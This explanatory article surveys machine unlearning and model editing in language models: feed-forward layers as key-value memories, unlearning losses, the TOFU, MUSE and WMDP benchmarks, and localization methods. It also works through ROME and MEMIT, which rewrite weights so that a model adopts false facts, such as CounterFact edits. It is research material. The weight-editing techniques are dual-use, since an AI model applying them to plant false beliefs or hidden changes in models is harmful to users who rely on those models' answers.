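# Locating knowledge in language models: from unlearning to model editing and knowledge insertion

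## How language models store facts, and what unlearning and editing change

Machine unlearning removes chosen knowledge or skills from a trained AI model without retraining it from scratch. In large language models, the systems behind chatbots, it usually targets private details about people, copyrighted text and knowledge that could help someone build a weapon. The field began with privacy law, according to *Simplicity Prevails* (Fan, Liu et al., 2024). Under the "right to be forgotten", people can ask for their data to be deleted, and a model may have memorized some of it.

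Three related tasks put knowledge into a model. Model editing changes a trained model's weights, the numbers set during training, so that the model gives a new answer about a particular fact. Knowledge insertion adds facts or skills that the model did not have. Continual learning adds knowledge repeatedly while preserving what the model already knows. All three tasks require choosing which weights to change and how to change them without damaging everything else the model has learned.

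### Inside a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. Text enters as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. An embedding table turns each token into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, which then passes through a stack of layers. Each layer adds its output to the vector, so at any depth the vector is the sum of the token's embedding and the outputs of all the layers so far. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream. What one layer adds stays there unless a later layer cancels it. After the last layer, a matrix converts the vector into a probability for every possible next token.

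A model's activations are the vectors its layers produce for each token as it runs. Activations vary with the prompt, but the weights change only when someone trains or edits the model.

A transformer alternates between attention layers and feed-forward layers, also called MLP layers. Attention layers move information between tokens. Given "Lyon is a city in the country of", they can carry what the model has computed at "Lyon" to the final "of", where it has to predict the answer. Feed-forward layers work on each token's vector separately. They hold about two-thirds of a transformer's parameters, according to *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (Geva, Schuster and colleagues, 2020), which proposed an influential account of what these layers do.

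A feed-forward layer consists of two matrices, K and V, with a simple non-linear function *f* between them (often one that turns negative numbers into zero). For an input vector **x**, leaving out constant terms, it computes

$$\mathrm{FF}(\mathbf{x}) = f(\mathbf{x}K^{\top})\,V = \sum_i f(\mathbf{x}\cdot\mathbf{k}_i)\,\mathbf{v}_i$$

Geva and colleagues interpret each row **k**ᵢ of K as a key and the corresponding row **v**ᵢ of V as its value. The layer compares the input with every key, and the better a key matches, the more of its value the layer adds to the residual stream.

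Suppose that one key matches the vector the model builds at "Lyon", and that its value pushes the prediction towards "France". When "Lyon" appears, the product **x**·**k**ᵢ is large, so the layer adds a large multiple of **v**ᵢ. When "Osaka" appears, the product is negative, so *f* turns it into zero and the layer adds none of **v**ᵢ. In this picture, an editor would first have to find the row that stores the fact, then either rewrite **v**ᵢ to make the model answer "Italy" or set it to zero to remove the fact.

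The evidence for the keys is fairly good. Geva and colleagues sampled 160 keys from a 16-layer model and collected the 25 training passages that activated each key most strongly. Graduate students found at least one recurring pattern for every key. The patterns in the lower layers were mostly surface features, such as ending in "substitutes", while those in the upper layers were more often topics, such as television shows.

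The values are harder to interpret. In the upper layers, a value's top-ranked next token matched the actual next token of its key's strongest example up to 3.5% of the time, which is thousands of times the chance rate. A typical input also activated hundreds of the 4,096 key-value pairs in a layer, and in at least 68% of cases the layer's top prediction differed from that of every individual pair. The Lyon example is therefore simplified, because a real fact usually comes from many rows at once.

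Newer models add a third matrix that gates the keys. Ye, Suzuki and colleagues (2025) applied the key-value view to these models in *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders*. They compared the layer's own keys and values with the features of a sparse autoencoder, a small extra network that rewrites activations as a sum of a few learned features. They tested how well individual features identify concepts on a middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B, and the original layer scored 0.876 and the autoencoder 0.879. But a transformer with random weights scored 0.837, so a high score on this test is weak evidence about what training has stored.

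Models can also store facts outside their feed-forward layers. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) found that early feed-forward layers play a key role in GPT-based models, but that factual associations in Qwen-based models are more concentrated in attention. In *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) trained a one-layer transformer on synthetic facts and found that it stored them in the subjects' embeddings. The feed-forward layer only selected the requested attribute. When the researchers froze that layer and swapped in suitable embeddings for a new set of facts, it retrieved the new facts without further training. This was a toy model, and tests on pretrained language models are preliminary. But if large models work partly this way, editing a feed-forward layer may disturb a general lookup procedure instead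 of a single fact.

### One loss for removing and adding

An unlearning method starts from a trained model, a forget set (examples of what the model should lose) and usually a retain set (examples of what it should keep). It aims to produce a model that behaves as if it had never seen the forget set. Retraining from scratch on the retain set alone achieves this exactly, but Lee, Huang and colleagues (2024) note in *MUSE* that it costs too much to be practical. Practical methods therefore approximate the retrained model.

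*Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* (Peleg, Singh and colleagues, 2026) points out that unlearning must remove a few target facts, however they are phrased, and preserve every other fact the model has. No data set can list all of those other facts.

Most methods minimize a loss with two terms, which Fan and colleagues write as

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\in D_f}\big[\ell_f(y\mid x;\theta)\big] \;+\; \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\in D_r}\big[\ell_r(y\mid x;\theta)\big]$$

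Here θ is the model's weights, *D_f* and *D_r* are the forget and retain sets, *x* is a prompt and *y* is its answer. The forget loss ℓ_f falls as the model becomes less likely to give the unwanted answer. The retain loss ℓ_r is usually the ordinary training loss, −log π(*y*|*x*), where π(*y*|*x*) is the probability the model assigns to the answer. Some methods instead penalize drift from the original model's predictions, measured by KL divergence. The number λ sets how much the retain set counts.

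Model editing fits the same formula. It starts with a trained model, a prompt *x* and a new answer *y*\*. The edited model should give *y*\* for that prompt and its paraphrases, and its other answers should not change. Editing replaces the forget term with −log π(*y*\*|*x*), which falls as the new answer becomes more likely, and keeps the retain term. Some editing methods solve for the weight change directly, without step-by-step training. Knowledge insertion applies the same term to new material, where there is no old answer to replace. Continual learning repeats the process, and the model has more to retain after each round.

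Some unlearning methods are already close to model editing. *Negative Preference Optimization* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) describes a forget loss that trains the model to give a substitute answer, either "I don't know" or a plausible made-up one. Training with this loss would be editing if the substitute were a fact someone wanted the model to state.

An edit specifies which answer should become more likely, whereas plain unlearning specifies only which answer should become less likely. The lost probability must shift to other outputs, and Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026) warn in *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* that these can include paraphrases of the content the method was meant to suppress.

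The loss also doesn't specify which weights may change. *Causal Routing for Unlearning* (2026) treats this as a separate choice. The method replaces the weight change Δ computed in training with *w* ⊙ Δ, where *w* has one entry per weight and ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. Weights with a zero entry in *w* stay fixed, and the rest are the editable weights. One way to choose *w* is localization, which is any procedure that identifies the weights, layers or directions carrying a piece of knowledge. The entries of *w* do not depend on whether Δ removes or adds a fact.

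### The common forget objectives

Gradient ascent reverses the sign of ordinary training, so it minimizes log π(*y*|*x*) on the forget set and makes the unwanted answer less likely with each step. Gradient difference adds the retain term. The problem with gradient ascent is that log π has no lower limit. Zhang and colleagues showed that the updates don't shrink even on examples the model has already forgotten, so the model keeps drifting and soon produces gibberish.

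Their remedy, negative preference optimization (NPO), compares the current model with the original one, π_ref:

$$\ell_{\mathrm{NPO}} = \frac{2}{\beta}\log\!\left(1+\left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right)^{\beta}\right)$$

The NPO loss cannot fall below zero, and its updates shrink as the answer becomes less likely than it was before unlearning, at a rate controlled by the constant β. Fan and colleagues found that NPO trained too weakly on the examples the model had memorized most strongly. Their method, SimNPO, drops the original model from the formula and adjusts for the length of the answer instead.

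### The benchmarks

*TOFU* (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024) introduced a benchmark of 200 invented authors with 20 question-answer pairs each. Researchers finetune a model on all of them, then try to make it forget 2, 10 or 20. The model can have learned about these authors only from this data, and retraining without the chosen authors takes little enough compute that researchers can compare the unlearned model with one that never learned about them. Forget quality comes from a statistical test of whether the two models differ, and the best score is 1. Model utility combines results on the remaining authors, real authors and general facts.

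Fan and colleagues ran the common objectives on the ten-author task with Llama-2-7B. The last column gives the overlap between the model's answers and the correct answers for authors it was supposed to remember.

| Model | Forget quality | Model utility | Overlap on kept authors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.00 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Retrained without the ten authors | 1.00 | 0.62 | 0.97 |
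| Gradient ascent | below 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Gradient difference | below 0.01 | 0.56 | 0.42 |
| NPO | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.47 |
| SimNPO | 0.99 | 0.58 | 0.54 |

SimNPO looks close to ideal on the two headline scores, but the last column shows that overlap on the authors the model should have kept fell by almost half. The averaged utility score barely reflects this drop.

MUSE tests how well unlearning methods remove real text, namely BBC news articles and the Harry Potter books, from a model. Its six criteria are whether the model still copies the text, recalls its facts or shows signs of having been trained on it, whether the model remains useful in general, and whether the method can handle large removals and repeated requests. Most of the eight methods tested reduced copying and recall to some degree, but only one avoided serious privacy leakage, and the methods often made the model less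 useful in general.

WMDP tests hazardous knowledge in biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemistry with four-choice questions, so guessing scores 25%. Researchers pair it with MMLU, a broad set of multiple-choice exam questions, to check how much other knowledge the model keeps. In *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024), Li, Pan and colleagues used a method that alters activations to lower the biosecurity score of the model Zephyr-7B from 65.5% to 29.3%, while its MMLU score fell only from 58.5% to 57.0%. The MMLU losses were concentrated in subjects related to the targeted knowledge, with large drops in virology and computer security. Researchers still use the two benchmarks together, for instance in *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026).

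All these tests mainly measure a model's outputs. A model can get every WMDP question wrong while its weights still hold the answers. Shankar and colleagues conclude that no method in their survey makes a model equivalent to one that was never trained on the data.

### Catastrophic forgetting and LoRA

When a neural network trains on new material, it often gets worse at things it could do before, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Each update lowers the loss on the current examples, and nothing in that loss protects older knowledge that depends on the same weights. People adding facts to a model want to avoid any forgetting, while those doing unlearning want to limit it to the chosen target. Both use much the same defences. They keep some older material in the training mix, as the retain term does, or limit how far the weights can move.

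LoRA (low-rank adaptation) is a common way to limit the update. *LoRA* (2021) freezes each original weight matrix W₀ and adds a trainable matrix BA, which is the product of two thin matrices. *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) gives typical sizes of 4,096 for the width of the original matrix and 8 for the shorter dimension of B and A. If the original matrix is square, B and A together have 8 × (4,096 + 4,096) = 65,536 trainable numbers, compared with about 16.8 million in the full matrix.

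LoRA can be used to remove or insert knowledge, but it does not identify where that knowledge is stored. It leaves the original weight matrix intact and adds BA, the product of two smaller matrices. BA can alter every entry of the resulting matrix, but its low rank restricts the pattern of changes. If BA is stored separately, anyone who can remove it from an "unlearned" model recovers the original.

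### The question of capability

Unlearning methods for finding a fact, limiting an update and protecting the rest of the model could also help someone add knowledge. Unlearning research may seem able only to help safety because unlearning itself removes knowledge, and Li and colleagues say it inherently reduces what a model can do.

A capability externality is an increase in general AI capability caused by safety work. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) includes a checklist that researchers can use to check whether their project has one, and treats a clear externality as some evidence, though not decisive, against the project's value for safety. For unlearning, the shared loss shows only that the tools could transfer, not how much research on removing knowledge, including research by AI agents, actually helps people add it.

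## Finding the weights that carry a fact

Some localization methods, or locators, swap activations while the model runs and measure how its answer changes. Others use gradients, which measure how much the loss would shift if a weight or activation changed slightly. A few read the weights without running the model.

### Causal tracing and attribution patching

Causal tracing, which Kevin Meng and colleagues introduced in 2022, disrupts a model's recall of a fact and then repairs one activation at a time. It starts from a prompt that the model already completes correctly, such as "Lyon is a city in the country of", and runs the model in three ways:

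1. Run the model normally, store its activations and record the probability of "France".
2. Add random noise to the embeddings of the subject, "Lyon", and run the model again. The probability of "France" drops.
3. Repeat the noisy run, but put back the stored activation at one token *t* and one layer *l*. Record how much of the probability returns.

The score for that position is

$$\text{effect}(t,l) = P_{\text{restored}}(\text{France}) - P_{\text{noisy}}(\text{France})$$

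Suppose the probability is 0.90 in the normal run and 0.10 in the noisy run, and that restoring layer 15 at the last token of "Lyon" raises it to 0.55, an effect of 0.45. Repeating step 3 for every token and layer, and averaging over many facts, shows where recall depends on the activations. *Do Localization Methods Actually Localize Memorized Data in LLMs?* (Chang, Thomason and Jia, 2023) reports that Meng and colleagues located such facts in the middle feed-forward layers, at the last token of the subject.

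The procedure is slow. A ten-token prompt in a 48-layer model needs 480 restored runs. Attribution patching approximates all of them with one normal run, one noisy run and one backward pass, which computes the gradient of the answer's probability with respect to every activation **h**:

$$\text{effect}(t,l) \approx (\mathbf{h}_{\text{normal}} - \mathbf{h}_{\text{noisy}})\cdot \nabla_{\mathbf{h}} P_{\text{noisy}}(\text{France})$$

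This assumes that the probability changes linearly as the activation moves from its noisy value to its normal one. The estimate can be badly wrong when the two values are far apart, so it is safer to use it to make a shortlist and then check the shortlist with real restorations.

Causal tracing identifies activations, but it doesn't determine which weights to edit. A large effect at layer 15 could mean that layer 15 stores the fact, or that an earlier layer retrieved it and the residual stream was carrying it through layer 15. Causal tracing can also suggest that a fact is stored at a single site when it is stored at many. Chang and colleagues tested this on text that GPT2-XL had memorized word for word. Switching off a fixed number of neurons erased much more of the target text when the neurons were spread across layers than when they were all in one layer, except when that layer was the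 lowest one tested. Switching off neurons there also badly damaged the model's recall of other text.

An unknown fact cannot be traced, because the model has no correct answer to recover. Someone inserting a fact can only use the locations found for similar facts that the model does know. Editing methods already work this way. In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) ran AlphaEdit, an editor whose choice of layers goes back to causal tracing, on the early-to-middle layers that earlier work had recommended, without doing any tracing of their own. This is riskier for model families such as Qwen, where factual associations are more concentrated in attention.

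### Scoring neurons and weights by their gradients

Gradient methods score each neuron, weight or module. A neuron here is one key-value pair in a feed-forward layer, and its activation *a* measures how strongly the input matches the key. "Knowledge neurons" are the small set of neurons that contribute most to a particular factual answer. In an example from Chang and colleagues, amplifying the knowledge neurons for "The capital of Ireland is" makes "Dublin" more likely.

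To find them, researchers raise one neuron's activation from zero to its usual value in *m* steps, compute the gradient of the answer's probability at each step, and combine the results:

$$\text{Score} = \frac{a}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\frac{\partial P(y\mid x)}{\partial a}\bigg|_{\text{activation}\,=\,\frac{j}{m}a}$$

The sum approximates how much probability the answer would lose if the neuron were off. A single gradient at the usual activation could understate this loss. If the model already gives "Dublin" a probability close to 1, making the neuron slightly stronger barely raises that probability, even when the neuron is the reason it is so high.

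*SIMU* (Agarwal, Pamnani and Hakkani-Tur, 2025) adapts the procedure to unlearning. It adds up gradients of the loss over the whole forget set and selects every neuron whose score exceeds a chosen fraction of the highest score in its layer. The paper reports that the signal was more concentrated in Llama-2-7B than in the smaller OLMo-1B. Because the score uses only the forget set, a neuron that supports ordinary grammar in those answers can score as highly as one that stores the private fact.

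Comparing the forget set with a retain set addresses this problem. Tian, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *To Forget or Not?*, consider a model that should forget where J.K. Rowling lives but still be able to name her most representative work. Their method, MemFlex, scores whole modules, meaning groups of weights such as one matrix. It replaces the correct answer to a forget-set question with a random one, computes the gradient of the loss, and averages over five such replacements. This gives a forget gradient *G_f* for each module, and the same steps on the retain set give a retain gradient *G_r*. A module becomes editable if

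$$\text{mean size of } G_f > \sigma \quad\text{and}\quad \cos(G_f, G_r) = \frac{G_f\cdot G_r}{\lVert G_f\rVert\,\lVert G_r\rVert} < \mu$$

where σ and μ are thresholds that the researchers choose. The cosine is 1 when the two gradients point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. Here is an invented example with three modules of two weights each, σ = 1 and μ = 0.5:

| Module | Forget gradient | Retain gradient | Mean size of forget gradient | Cosine | Result |
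|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (3, 4) | (4, 3) | 3.5 | 0.96 | Rejected |
| B | (3, 4) | (0.4, −0.3) | 3.5 | 0 | Editable |
| C | (0.3, 0.4) | (0.4, −0.3) | 0.35 | 0 | Rejected |

The weights in module A affect both the forget set and the retain set. A step that disrupts the answers in the forget set would disrupt those in the retain set almost as much, so MemFlex freezes these weights. Module B affects the forget set just as much, but a small step along its forget gradient barely affects the retain set, so MemFlex updates it. Module C has too little effect on the forget set to be worth changing.

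A weakness of this rule is that the cosine ignores the length of the retain gradient. If module A's retain gradient were (0.004, 0.003), the module would hardly matter to the retain set, but MemFlex would still reject it.

WAGLE works on individual weights. Jia, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *WAGLE*, start by asking how the forget loss would change if one weight changed slightly and the model then readjusted to keep its retain loss as low as possible. Computing this exactly would require the full matrix of second derivatives of the retain loss, which is far too large for a language model. They replace that matrix with a single constant γ, and the score of weight θᵢ becomes

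$$S_i = \theta_i\, g^f_i \;-\; \frac{1}{\gamma}\, g^r_i\, g^f_i$$

where *g^f* and *g^r* are the gradients of the forget and retain losses for that weight. The first term estimates the effect of shrinking or growing the weight, and the second corrects for the readjustment. WAGLE ranks weights by the size of *S*, ignoring its sign, and makes the top ones editable.

This does not necessarily exclude weights that matter to both sets. For example, two weights of 0.02 might each have a forget gradient of 0.001, while only one has a retain gradient, also of 0.001. With the γ of 10⁻⁶ that Jia and colleagues used on the TOFU and WMDP benchmarks, the shared weight scores about −1 and the unshared one 0.00002, so WAGLE would choose the shared weight first. With the γ of 10⁴ that they used for removing the Harry Potter books, the two scores are almost equal. WAGLE therefore relies on the retain term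 in the later training to protect shared weights, whereas MemFlex freezes them beforehand.

Gradient scores are the easiest to reuse for insertion. Researchers can compute the gradient of the model's loss on a sentence it has never seen and compare it with the retain gradient in the same way. The comparison would show which weights they could change to insert the new fact with little damage to the retained answers, but not where the fact belongs, since the model does not store it yet. The knowledge-neuron score is harder to reuse because it measures which neurons support an answer the model already gives.

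### Reading weights through the output vocabulary

Researchers can apply the model's last matrix, **E**, directly to a value vector **v**ᵢ from a feed-forward layer, which gives a score for every token:

$$\mathbf{s} = E\,\mathbf{v}_i$$

The tokens with the largest entries in **s** are the ones this value vector promotes. If they were "Hogwarts", "wizard", "Gryffindor" and "wand", the vector would probably encode something about Harry Potter. The method needs only the weights and someone to judge the resulting lists, without any prompts, forget set or gradients.

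Hong, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsic Test of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces*, built ConceptVectors, a benchmark of hundreds of concepts and the weight vectors that encode them in two open models. They call these weights "concept vectors", a term that more often means a direction in activation space. The benchmark tests whether unlearning changes these weights as well as the model's answers. Existing unlearning methods barely changed the vectors and mostly suppressed their effect while the model ran. Ablating the vectors directly removed the associated knowledge and made the model less vulnerable to attacks meant to extract it.

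The ablation result is good evidence that these vectors carry knowledge, since ablating a vector with a misleading list of tokens would not have this effect. But the result applies only to concepts the method can find. A benchmark built from readable vectors leaves out any concept spread thinly over many rows, and unlearning methods could behave differently on those concepts.

To insert knowledge, an editor could use the lists to find rows that already deal with a topic, and might add a related fact there. But a single row may affect many facts. For example, changing a row that promotes Harry Potter vocabulary to add one fact about the books could damage others. The lists also can't identify a row for a concept that was absent from the model's training data.

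### Ranking modules for a whole skill

Causal tracing needs a subject to corrupt and an answer to recover, and a skill such as answering questions about biological weapons has neither. In *Where, What, and How to Forget*, Das and Roy (2026) instead pair each hazardous question from WMDP with a benign one on the same topic, with similar wording and length. Their method, LOCUS, compares the two by swapping activations in both directions.

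The score *s* is the model's raw score for the correct option minus its average score for the other options. For each module, LOCUS runs the hazardous question with the module's activation from the benign one and measures how far *s* falls. It then runs the benign question with the activation from the hazardous one and measures how far *s* rises. The module's causal score is the sum of the two, averaged over 128 pairs:

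$$C = \big[s(x_h) - s(x_h;\,\text{benign activation})\big] + \big[s(x_b;\,\text{hazardous activation}) - s(x_b)\big]$$

The fall shows how much the skill depends on the module, and the rise shows how much of the skill the module's activation can produce on its own. Causal tracing measures only something like the rise, so it can give a module a high score even if the model could perform the skill without it.

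Testing every small component this way would take too long, so LOCUS narrows the search in stages. It ranks layers and keeps the top 20%, then does the same for the attention and feed-forward blocks inside those layers, and again for the matrices inside those blocks. In the remaining matrices, it scores each weight by |*W* × gradient of the loss| and by default makes the top 1% editable. Das and Roy point out that only the choice of modules is based on causal evidence, since the weights are chosen by another gradient score.

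They repeated the localization with different random seeds on three models:

| Model | Share of causal effect in the top 20% of modules | Overlap of selected modules between runs | Rank agreement between runs (Kendall's τ) | Selected modules in the same layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 58% | 0.74 | 0.79 | 84% |
| Gemma-3-4B-IT | 51% | 0.70 | 0.75 | 81% |
| Phi-4-mini | 47% | 0.65 | 0.70 | 77% |

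The overlap is the number of modules selected in both runs divided by the number selected in at least one. An overlap of 0.70 means that about 82% of the modules from one run reappear in the other, if both select the same number. A τ of 0.75 means that two runs put about seven in eight pairs of modules in the same order.

These figures are fairly high, but a separate analysis in the same paper is less reassuring. Das and Roy ran the localization four times for each model and each WMDP subject and correlated the full lists of scores. Runs on the same subject generally agreed better than runs on different subjects, but some pairs agreed noticeably less well. Some runs on different subjects also correlated, possibly because LOCUS partly locates something all three subjects share, such as the ability to answer technical multiple-choice questions.

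A skill is probably harder to locate than a fact. Answering a biosecurity question takes many separate facts, along with general abilities the model also needs for other tasks, such as reading the question and ruling out options. The result also depends on the benign partner. If the partner is too different, the swaps locate the topic of biology, and if it is too similar, they cancel out part of the skill.

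Something similar already happens with memorized text. *Guess or Recall?* (2025) contrasts a single fact with a memorized paragraph, which a model reconstructs from many triggers entangled with its general language ability. In *Memorization Sinks* (2025), removing the neurons that two locators had identified damaged the model more when the memorized text was natural than when it was an artificial test sequence. The LOCUS figures fit this pattern, with between 37% and 46% of the causal effect for one WMDP subject lying outside even the top 30% of modules.

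LOCUS could only partly guide an insertion. If a model lacks a skill, no run contains an activation that supplies it, so the second swap has nothing to copy. The ranking might help strengthen a skill the model already partly has. It could also show which modules to freeze while adding something unrelated.

### The circularity problem

A stable ranking can still be wrong, since a locator may make the same mistake in every run. Checking its accuracy requires knowing where the knowledge is, which nobody knows for an ordinary pretrained model. Boglioni and colleagues point out that using a second locator as the reference is circular. The test would measure only whether the two methods agree, and both could be wrong.

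Switching off the located neurons weakens a model's recall of a memorized passage, but it also weakens recall of other passages. Chang and colleagues collected text that three models had memorized during pretraining and used several locators to find the neurons responsible for each passage. They then switched off the top 0.5% of neurons and measured accuracy on the target passage and on the other memorized passages. The best method for erasing the target was Hard Concrete, which learns a mask over many neurons at once. On Pythia-6.9B, it lowered accuracy by 57.7 percentage points on the target and 14.7 points on the other passages. A locator based on the knowledge-neuron procedure lowered accuracy by 32.3 and 4.9 points, respectively. Switching off random neurons changed accuracy by at most 0.2 points.

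So the locators found neurons that mattered for the target passage, but those neurons were not specific to it. In GPT2-XL, erasing one postal address also damaged other addresses, and something similar happened among poems, Shakespeare and the Bible. The locator may have chosen the wrong neurons, or the model may use the same neurons for related passages. Chang and colleagues could not tell which, because they had no independent record of where the model stored each passage. Boglioni and colleagues cite this work as showing that the neurons are "largely shared", but that claim is stronger than the results support, because the damage to other passages was on average much smaller than the damage to the target.

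Locators can also be tested on knowledge planted in the model. Chang and colleagues took 156 sentences defining things that became prominent in 2021, after the models' training data ended. For each sentence they finetuned a separate copy of the model, allowing only a random 1% or 0.1% of the feed-forward value vectors to change, so they knew exactly where the sentence was stored. All five locators they tested did much better than chance. When the sentence was in 0.1% of the vectors and a locator could select 0.5%, Hard Concrete found more than 80% of the right ones in three of four models. The planted and natural tests ranked the locators in the same order, which suggests that success on planted text is some evidence of success on text memorized in ordinary training.

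Boglioni and colleagues got a much worse result with a harder test. They trained models of 1 and 7 billion parameters on the personal details of 1,200 invented people, divided into six groups. Training on each group could update only that group's own random 5% of the individual weights in most of the model. They then ran unlearning methods and checked whether the weights holding the unwanted details had changed more than the others. Their measure is 0.5 for random changes and 1 for perfect targeting. On email addresses in the smaller model, the best ordinary method, SimNPO, scored 0.515. MemFlex and AlphaEdit scored no higher, although both change only components that a locator marks as relevant.

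The two results are compatible. Chang and colleagues planted information in whole neurons and tested whether locating methods could find them, while Boglioni and colleagues planted it in weights scattered at random and measured which weights unlearning changed. Random scattering gives every large module roughly the same share of the unwanted details, so choosing between modules, as MemFlex does, can hardly help. The low score shows that these methods cannot pick out individual weights. It is weaker evidence about whether they can find knowledge that ordinary training has concentrated in particular layers or neurons.

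The planting experiments also show that a new sentence does not need one particular place in the network, at least when the model has to learn only one and repeat it word for word. Chang and colleagues chose the vectors at random, and the models learned each sentence almost perfectly. A locator could still help with insertion by identifying the weights that other knowledge depends on, so that the new material can go elsewhere.

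## Rewriting a fact and erasing it with the same weight update

Several editing methods calculate a weight change by solving an equation. Researchers specify the key that a model uses to look up a fact and the output that a layer should give for that key. The update rewrites the fact if the output encodes a new answer, and removes the fact if the output encodes a refusal or nothing at all. Unlearning researchers later adopted these editing methods.

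### ROME: one fact, one matrix

*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022), the paper that introduced causal tracing, also introduced ROME (rank-one model editing). ROME edits the second matrix, W, of one feed-forward layer in the middle of the model. It treats W as a memory that turns a key **k** into a value **v** = W**k**. The key is the full list of the layer's neuron activations at the last token of the subject, such as "Lyon", whereas Geva and colleagues use "key" for one row of the first matrix. The value is everything the layer then adds to the residual stream.

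To make a model answer that Lyon is in Italy, ROME works in three steps:

1. Run the model on "Lyon" after each of 50 short random texts and average the activations. The average is **k**.
2. Keep the weights fixed and search for an output vector **v** that makes the model answer "Italy". A penalty keeps its predictions for "Lyon is a" close to the original ones, so that it still treats Lyon as a city.
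3. Change W so that it maps **k** to **v**, while disturbing the outputs for other keys as little as possible.

The third step has an exact solution. Let the columns of K be the keys the layer already stores, and let Δ be the change in W. ROME assumes that W already fits the stored keys and values as well as any matrix can, so it only has to keep ΔK small. With C = KKᵀ, the problem is

$$\min_{\Delta}\ \lVert \Delta K\rVert^2 = \operatorname{tr}(\Delta C\Delta^{\top}) \quad\text{subject to}\quad \Delta\mathbf{k} = \mathbf{v}-W\mathbf{k}$$

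At the minimum, ΔC must equal **u kᵀ** for some vector **u**, which gives Δ = **u**(C⁻¹**k**)ᵀ. Putting this into the constraint gives **u**, and the update is

$$\Delta = \frac{(\mathbf{v}-W\mathbf{k})\,(C^{-1}\mathbf{k})^{\top}}{\mathbf{k}^{\top}C^{-1}\mathbf{k}}$$

The numerator multiplies a column by a row, which makes Δ a matrix of rank one. The column, **v** − W**k**, is the residual, the gap between the desired output and the layer's current output. The row determines how much the update changes the layer's output for other keys. C is the covariance of the keys (without subtracting their mean), and ROME estimates it from a sample of Wikipedia text because nobody has a list of what the layer stores. Multiplying by C⁻¹ steers the update away from directions that many keys share.

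As a two-dimensional example, let W be the identity matrix, C = diag(1, 4), and the key to edit **k** = (1, 1). This C would result from storing the key (1, 0) once and (0, 1) four times, so (1, 0) is rare and (0, 1) is common. Then C⁻¹**k** = (1, 0.25) and **k**ᵀC⁻¹**k** = 1.25, and dividing the first by the second gives the row (0.8, 0.2). The layer's current output for **k** is (1, 1).

Suppose that (3, 1) encodes the new answer. The residual is (2, 0), and the update is

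$$\Delta_{\text{write}} = \begin{pmatrix}2\\0\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}0.8 & 0.2\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}1.6 & 0.4\\ 0 & 0\end{pmatrix}$$

To erase the fact, set **v** = (0, 0). The residual is now (−1, −1), and

$$\Delta_{\text{erase}} = \begin{pmatrix}-1\\-1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}0.8 & 0.2\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}-0.8 & -0.2\\ -0.8 & -0.2\end{pmatrix}$$

| Key | Output before | After writing | After erasing |
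|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1), the edited key | (1, 1) | (3, 1) | (0, 0) |
| (1, 0), rare | (1, 0) | (2.6, 0) | (0.2, −0.8) |
| (0, 1), common | (0, 1) | (0.4, 1) | (−0.2, 0.8) |

In both cases, the common key's output moves a quarter as far as the rare key's. Writing and erasing differ only in the residual, so a better estimate of the key, covariance or row would help both tasks.

Setting **v** to zero is a crude way to erase a fact. The key identifies the subject, not the question about it, so a zero output removes everything this layer adds about Lyon, including facts that should stay. Other layers can still supply the answer. Researchers usually search instead for a **v** that makes the model refuse that one question.

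Meng, Bau and colleagues tested ROME on CounterFact, their dataset of 21,919 false statements for a model to adopt. In each of 7,500 tests, they made a single edit to GPT-2 XL. The edited model almost always gave the false answer a higher probability than the true one, and did so for 96.4% of paraphrases. On questions about similar subjects, which should not change, the true answer had the higher probability 75.4% of the time, down from 78.1% before editing. Finetuning a single layer also made nearly every edit succeed, but the score on similar subjects fell to 40.4%.

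The edited models often used the new fact in other text. After ROME changed Pierre Curie's field from physics to medicine, GPT-2 XL wrote that Curie was known for inventing the first vaccine. But ROME edits facts in only one direction. Editing a fact about the Space Needle does not change the model's answer when someone asks for Seattle's iconic landmark. Changing that answer takes a second edit.

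### MEMIT and AlphaEdit: thousands of facts

ROME forces the new output to be exact, and repeated edits soon damage the model. Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, replaced it with MEMIT, which solves for many facts together. MEMIT minimizes the total squared error on old and new keys. If the columns of K₁ are the new keys and the columns of R are their residuals, the update is

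$$\Delta_{\text{MEMIT}} = R K_1^{\top}\,(C_0 + K_1K_1^{\top})^{-1}$$

C₀ is the covariance of the old keys multiplied by a constant that sets how much they count, typically 15,000. Because MEMIT balances errors on new facts against errors on old ones, an edited output can fall short of its target. In the two-dimensional example, with C₀ = diag(1, 4), MEMIT would move the output for **k** from (1, 1) to about (2.1, 1), when the target is (3, 1).

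MEMIT also divides each edit among several layers. In GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, causal tracing pointed to layers 3 to 8. For each fact, MEMIT first finds the vector that layer 8 should produce. It then updates the layers in order to close the gap between this vector and what layer 8 currently produces. Layer 3 closes a sixth of the gap, layer 4 closes a fifth of what remains, and so on until layer 8 closes the rest. MEMIT recomputes the activations after each update, since changing one layer alters the input to the layers above.

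After 10,000 CounterFact edits to GPT-J, MEMIT had made 98.9% of the new answers more probable than the true ones. Its score on similar subjects was 73.7%. ROME, applied to one fact after another, scored about 50% on both tests, which is no better than guessing because each test compares only two answers. ROME's performance had begun to decline by 32 edits.

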